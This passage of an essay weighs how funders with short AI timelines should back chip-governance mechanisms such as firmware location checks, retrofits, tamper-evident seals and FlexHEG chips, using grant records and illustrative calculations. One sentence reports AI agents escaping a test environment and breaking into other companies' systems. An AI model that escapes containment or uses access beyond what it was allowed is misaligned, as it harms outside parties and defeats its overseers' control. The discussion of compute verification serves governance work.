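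Hedging in stages also carries the risk that a weak mechanism adopted first becomes the permanent standard. Congress might write its technique into law, companies that have paid for it might resist paying again, and officials might decide that the problem is solved. Hardware can make the choice even harder to undo. Ansari notes that if someone breaks the cryptography built into a chip's circuits, the owner has to replace the hardware.

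On the invented figures for the three stages, adding firmware to a plan for retrofits and tamper-proof chips gains 0.25 with Greenblatt's weights, because firmware covers the four years before the retrofits arrive. If firmware became the permanent standard and the later stages never arrived, the programme would lose 1.60. Starting with firmware would be a mistake if the chance of this happening were above about 16%. On Kokotajlo's forecast the gain is 0.35 and the loss 0.98, so the limit is about 36%. People with longer timelines have more reason to worry about weak early standards, because they have more to lose from missing the later stages.

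Early mechanisms could also help bring about later ones. Forecasting AI Futures suggests that a legal requirement for location checks might encourage companies to develop tamper-evident hardware. That would work best if the law specified the result a mechanism had to achieve, such as surviving an attack by an independent team with a stated budget, and raised that budget every few years. Companies could then meet the rule with firmware at first, but would know years ahead when firmware would no longer be enough.

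## Why people with short timelines disagree about funding this work

Funders have already had to choose between quick mechanisms and slow ones. The sums were small and many of the results aren't public, but the record shows which parts of the work funders thought were worth trying.

### What funders paid for

The most detailed record is Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), which lists grants that three funders planned in the second half of 2024. The funders were Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype ($2.7 million); the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk ($1 million); and Blake Borgeson ($0.4 million). The round was only for projects that would show FlexHEG was feasible or bring it closer to use. About three quarters of the money was for three companies: Earendil ($1.34 million for two projects),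 Amodo Design ($1.23 million) and TamperSec ($0.46 million). Nearly all the rest was for university teams. The fund's method favours projects that at least one adviser is excited about over projects that every adviser mildly likes, which suits a field where nobody knows which design will work.

The grants didn't lead to a working FlexHEG. The early prototype dates from the same month as the funding, according to Forecasting AI Futures, so the grants probably didn't pay for it.

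The next attempt came in 2025, when Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2–10 million in total. Longview, which advises donors on threats from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, wanted mechanisms that could be in use within one to five years, so it preferred firmware updates and retrofits to anything that needed a new chip. But it also considered giving $2–10 million to start a research organisation that would produce working FlexHEGs, a design it called highly ambitious, within two to three years.

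The seed money would not have been enough to build a working FlexHEG, which Petrie and Aarne estimate would take 40 to 90 person-years. At an illustrative $300,000 per person-year, that would cost $12–27 million, and the largest seed grant would have covered about 33 person-years. The organisation would have needed a second funder before it had anything to show a government.

Outsiders can't easily tell what the call achieved. Longview Philanthropy says it directed over $50 million in 2025 and helped turn hardware-enabled mechanisms into a field. Its *Frontier AI Fund* supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, but offers its spending report only to people considering a gift of more than $100,000. If Longview did find founders for a FlexHEG organisation, they don't seem to have started work by early 2026.

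The British government's research agency, ARIA, has also helped. Forecasting AI Futures reports that ARIA supported the FlexHEG initiative, and guesses that this was connected to its Safeguarded AI programme. This is plausible because Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, used to direct that programme. But only one of the 15 small projects in ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* concerns hardware, and initial grants of this kind are worth at most £500,000.

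A larger ARIA programme was open to applicants in 2026. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Scaling Trust*, the programme has nearly £50 million and offers teams between £100,000 and £3 million for projects of up to 18 months. ARIA has confirmed that it covers tamper-resistant hardware. Its purpose is to let AI agents negotiate and coordinate securely, so a team could use the money to develop part of a governance chip but would need other funding for the rest.

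Smaller technical results have continued to appear. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) tested a way to recognise a chip by physical quirks of its hardware instead of by a stored key, which a determined owner might extract and copy. The method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. It is unclear whether any of these funders paid for the research, or whether the method would still work on 100,000 chips that age and run at different temperatures.

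### Who the mechanism has to stop

Suppose two donors both give even odds of transformative AI by the start of 2030. One refuses to fund chip governance because tamper-proof chips would arrive too late, while the other funds retrofits to existing chips. They agree about the dates but disagree about who would try to get around the controls.

The second donor might reason as Longview does. Longview believes that governments can check ordinary companies without special hardware, and that hardware probably can't stop a rival state that tampers openly. So it is most interested in the covert adversaries that CNAS described.

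Even weak seals can deter such an owner if a secret project would mean breaking many of them. Suppose that opening one sealed server carries only a 1% chance of leaving a trace that an inspector would find. If the chances are independent, the probability that an inspector finds at least one trace after the owner opens 500 servers is

1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>,

or about 99%. Someone who wants a single chip would probably get away with it, whereas a state that needs thousands for a secret training run probably would not.

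The chances of leaving a trace are independent only if each opening leaves one for separate reasons. If the owner finds a method that never leaves a trace, it will work on every server. Adversarial testing could show whether such a method exists. Longview offered to fund teams of attackers, competitions for vetted experts, and competitions open to anyone. It was particularly interested in flaws that nobody can patch once a chip leaves the factory.

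The second donor has fewer options with software alone. An owner could in principle use cryptographic proofs to show what a chip computed without revealing any data or needing new hardware, but IFP thinks the proofs still require far too much computation for AI. The early prototype for location checks that Longview wanted to improve depends on the security of the server's ordinary processor, which the owner controls.

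### Whether inspections would be enough

A third donor with the same forecast might fund inspectors instead of chips. Longview sees inspections and tamper-proof cameras as complements to hardware, as well as rules against moving chips or taking them offline and diplomatic penalties for suspected tampering. It also wanted sensors that measure a server's power use, heat or electromagnetic emissions, so that an inspector could estimate how much computing the server does and whether it is training or running a model. Technicians could install these sensors without the chipmaker's help.

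Some of the disagreement is about labels. Longview funded such sensors, or meant to, as hardware-enabled mechanisms, while a sceptic might call them an alternative to those mechanisms. The important disagreement is about whether governments would let inspectors in, because without inspectors a treaty would need tamper-proof chips. So donors have the best reason to give up on verifying a treaty through chips if they expect AI by 2030 and also expect the US and China to refuse each other's inspectors.

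Governments could also monitor chip factories and limit production. Hiding the production of advanced chips is probably much harder than hiding a training run, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that strict governance of even one part of the AI supply chain can be useful. A limit on production would not affect chips already in data centres, which matters more if timelines are short. But if total computing power doubles every year, seven eighths of what exists at the start of 2030 will have come from chips made after the start of 2027. A limit would therefore have a large effect within three years, provided governments agreed to it almost immediately.

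### What carries over, and who would do the work

Greenblatt expects work designed for short timelines to stay useful if timelines turn out to be long, but expects work designed for long timelines to be less useful if they turn out to be short. Whether this is true of chip governance can determine what a person should fund, even when people agree on timelines.

Let *p* be the chance that AI arrives early. Let *a* be the share of its value that early-focused work keeps if AI arrives late, and *b* the share that late-focused work keeps if AI arrives early. If both kinds of work do the same good in the case they are meant for, the early-focused work is better when

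*p* / (1 − *p*) > (1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*).

Someone who roughly shares Greenblatt's view might guess that *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.2, and should then choose early-focused work whenever *p* is above about 27%. Someone who thinks both kinds of work carry over equally well should choose it only when *p* is above 50%. If both put *p* at 40%, the first should fund firmware and the second chips.

For chip hardware, *b* may be higher than for most slow work, because the same security features protect AI models from theft. Longview notes that AI companies are hiring for hardware security, and it wanted to fund a device that limits how fast data can leave the servers holding a model. Suppose the model's file is 500 gigabytes and the device lets out one gigabyte an hour. A thief would need about three weeks to copy the file, which gives the company time to notice. Customers could still receive text normally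 because text takes up little space.

On the other hand, *a* may be lower for firmware than Greenblatt's general view suggests, because the servers that check locations, the procedures for handling keys and the trained staff would all carry over. But firmware could become a weak permanent standard, in which case the early work would do harm in the long run.

People with short timelines also disagree about whether money or skill is the bottleneck. Longview's call suggests skill is scarce. Longview looked for founders who had built complex, security-critical hardware in industry, offered to pair applicants with collaborators, and wanted to pay for workshops because experts in hardware security, cryptography and AI safety rarely meet. A FlexHEG organisation would need 13 to 45 full-time staff, most of them specialists, to do 40 to 90 person-years of work in two to three years.

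Some of those specialists might otherwise be protecting today's models, but most hardware security engineers don't work on AI risk. Hiring one from a company that makes payment cards would take almost nothing away from other AI safety work except the money for the salary. Someone who expects AI by 2030 could therefore sensibly support a FlexHEG team that recruits from other industries and oppose one that recruits from AI companies.

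### Large funders and individuals

Campos thinks AI will probably arrive fairly soon, but he wants large funders to plan for the full range of dates they consider possible and to pay for some work that would matter only if AI arrives late. Ord similarly wants funders to consider the shape of the whole portfolio, and individuals to consider their own contribution to it. A funder can spread hundreds of grants over four presidential terms, but an engineer can't spread one career that thinly.

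This explains how a researcher who says she wouldn't work on tamper-proof chips can have the same timelines as a funder who pays for them. Small donors create a problem when each acts as though they were the whole field. If twenty of them share Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 and all pay for firmware, the field will have funded nothing for the 24% chance that AI arrives after the start of 2037.

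Ord thinks that people working on AI risk already hedge strongly against AI arriving early and may even be betting on it. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains their best option about half the time after they allow for AI timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. This could easily be true of an expert in tamper-resistant enclosures.

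Short timelines may also justify taking more risk. Campos argues that people with little time can't try several strategies in turn and should accept a higher chance of failure. An organisation that aims to build a FlexHEG in two to three years is taking that kind of risk. One commenter on his essay worried that such gambles look good only to people who are overconfident about their timelines, and that the losses in other cases would outweigh the gains. This objection seems weaker for a FlexHEG team, which would mostly lose money and staff time, than for, say, a confrontational political campaign that could discredit the field for years.

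### Whether the arrival date is fixed

Governments and companies partly choose when AI arrives, but the arguments above treat the date as something to predict. A verified slowdown would need tools for checking compliance, and it would also provide more time to finish and install them. On this view, someone with short timelines has more reason to fund chip governance, because it is one of the few ways to lengthen those timelines. One commenter on Ord's essay argued more generally that the sooner AI arrives, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment in time, which strengthens the case for delay.

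The idea became much more prominent in 2026. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, including those of chief executives and chief scientists (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*). The signatories wrote that the world "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), they also said that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi stresses this and endorses the request.

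The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In early September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a statement by the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws, who called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately.

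Later that month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing down enough to gain an extra year or two. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had already compared the slow pace of governments to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

The prisoner's dilemma explains why a promise to slow down isn't enough. Each company or country does best by racing, whatever the others do, though all would prefer that nobody raced. If each side can check on the others, it can make its own restraint conditional on theirs. The original FlexHEG memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, relies on the same point, arguing that governments can impose safety rules only if they can be sure nobody could credibly flout them. However, verification doesn't help with a government that would rather win the race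 than have everyone stop.

A rough calculation shows how much time a limit on computing power could buy. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power of the largest training runs grows four to five times a year, and that better algorithms add the equivalent of another factor of three. If governments froze the first and the second continued, the remaining wait would stretch by a factor of

(ln 4.5 + ln 3) / ln 3 ≈ 2.4.

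A freeze would add about 1.4 years for each year remaining, so five years would become about twelve, but a freeze with six months to go would add only about eight months. Algorithms might improve more slowly without more chips for experiments, which would lengthen the delay, but AI might also speed up research on algorithms, which would shorten it. If algorithms were already improving tenfold each year, the freeze would add only about 0.65 years for each year remaining.

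This supports the objection that governments will probably agree to slow down too late. They are most likely to act after a frightening incident, perhaps months before transformative AI, when limiting computing power would achieve the least. The next table shows the chance that each mechanism is ready in time, assuming that transformative AI would otherwise arrive in January 2030 and that every lag in Petrie and Aarne's ranges is equally likely.

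| Extra time from a slowdown | Retrofit, work starts January 2027 | Retrofit, work starts July 2029 | New chip design, work starts January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 100% | 0% | 7% |
| 2 years | 100% | 25% | 31% |
| 5 years | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The extra year or two that Amodei wants would be enough to finish a retrofit that engineers had started well beforehand, but probably not to develop a new chip. If nobody started until governments agreed in July 2029, even the retrofit would probably be late. The argument that a slowdown creates time to build the tools is therefore strongest if funders pay for them before the slowdown. It supports tamper-proof chips only if the slowdown lasts for many years, and the parties would have to rely on inspectors and seals in the meantime.

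The other reply is that a slowdown could rely on much simpler checks. Amodei's own proposal began with outside evaluators working inside AI companies, followed by coordination among the companies and then global cooperation, according to ANI. An evaluator inside OpenAI can find out about a training run without monitoring the chips. Governments have also acted without new hardware. In 2026 Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of US officials' concerns, Fortune reports.

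Those episodes concerned the release of models, and a company can keep training a model it isn't allowed to release. They also involved American companies obeying their own government. An agreement among a handful of American companies could probably rely on evaluators, audits and legal penalties, so someone who expects that kind of slowdown has little reason to fund chip governance. An agreement with China is harder, since neither government is likely to let the other's evaluators into its leading companies. For people with short timelines, the best reason to fund seals, sensors and location checks is that they could help verify such an agreement.

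Funding elaborate verification could even do some harm if officials came to believe they needed it before slowing down at all. A government that doesn't want to pause could point to the unfinished FlexHEG as its reason for waiting, even though inspections and a limit on chip production were already available. Funders can reduce this risk by paying for the simple checks first and saying publicly that an agreement could start with those.
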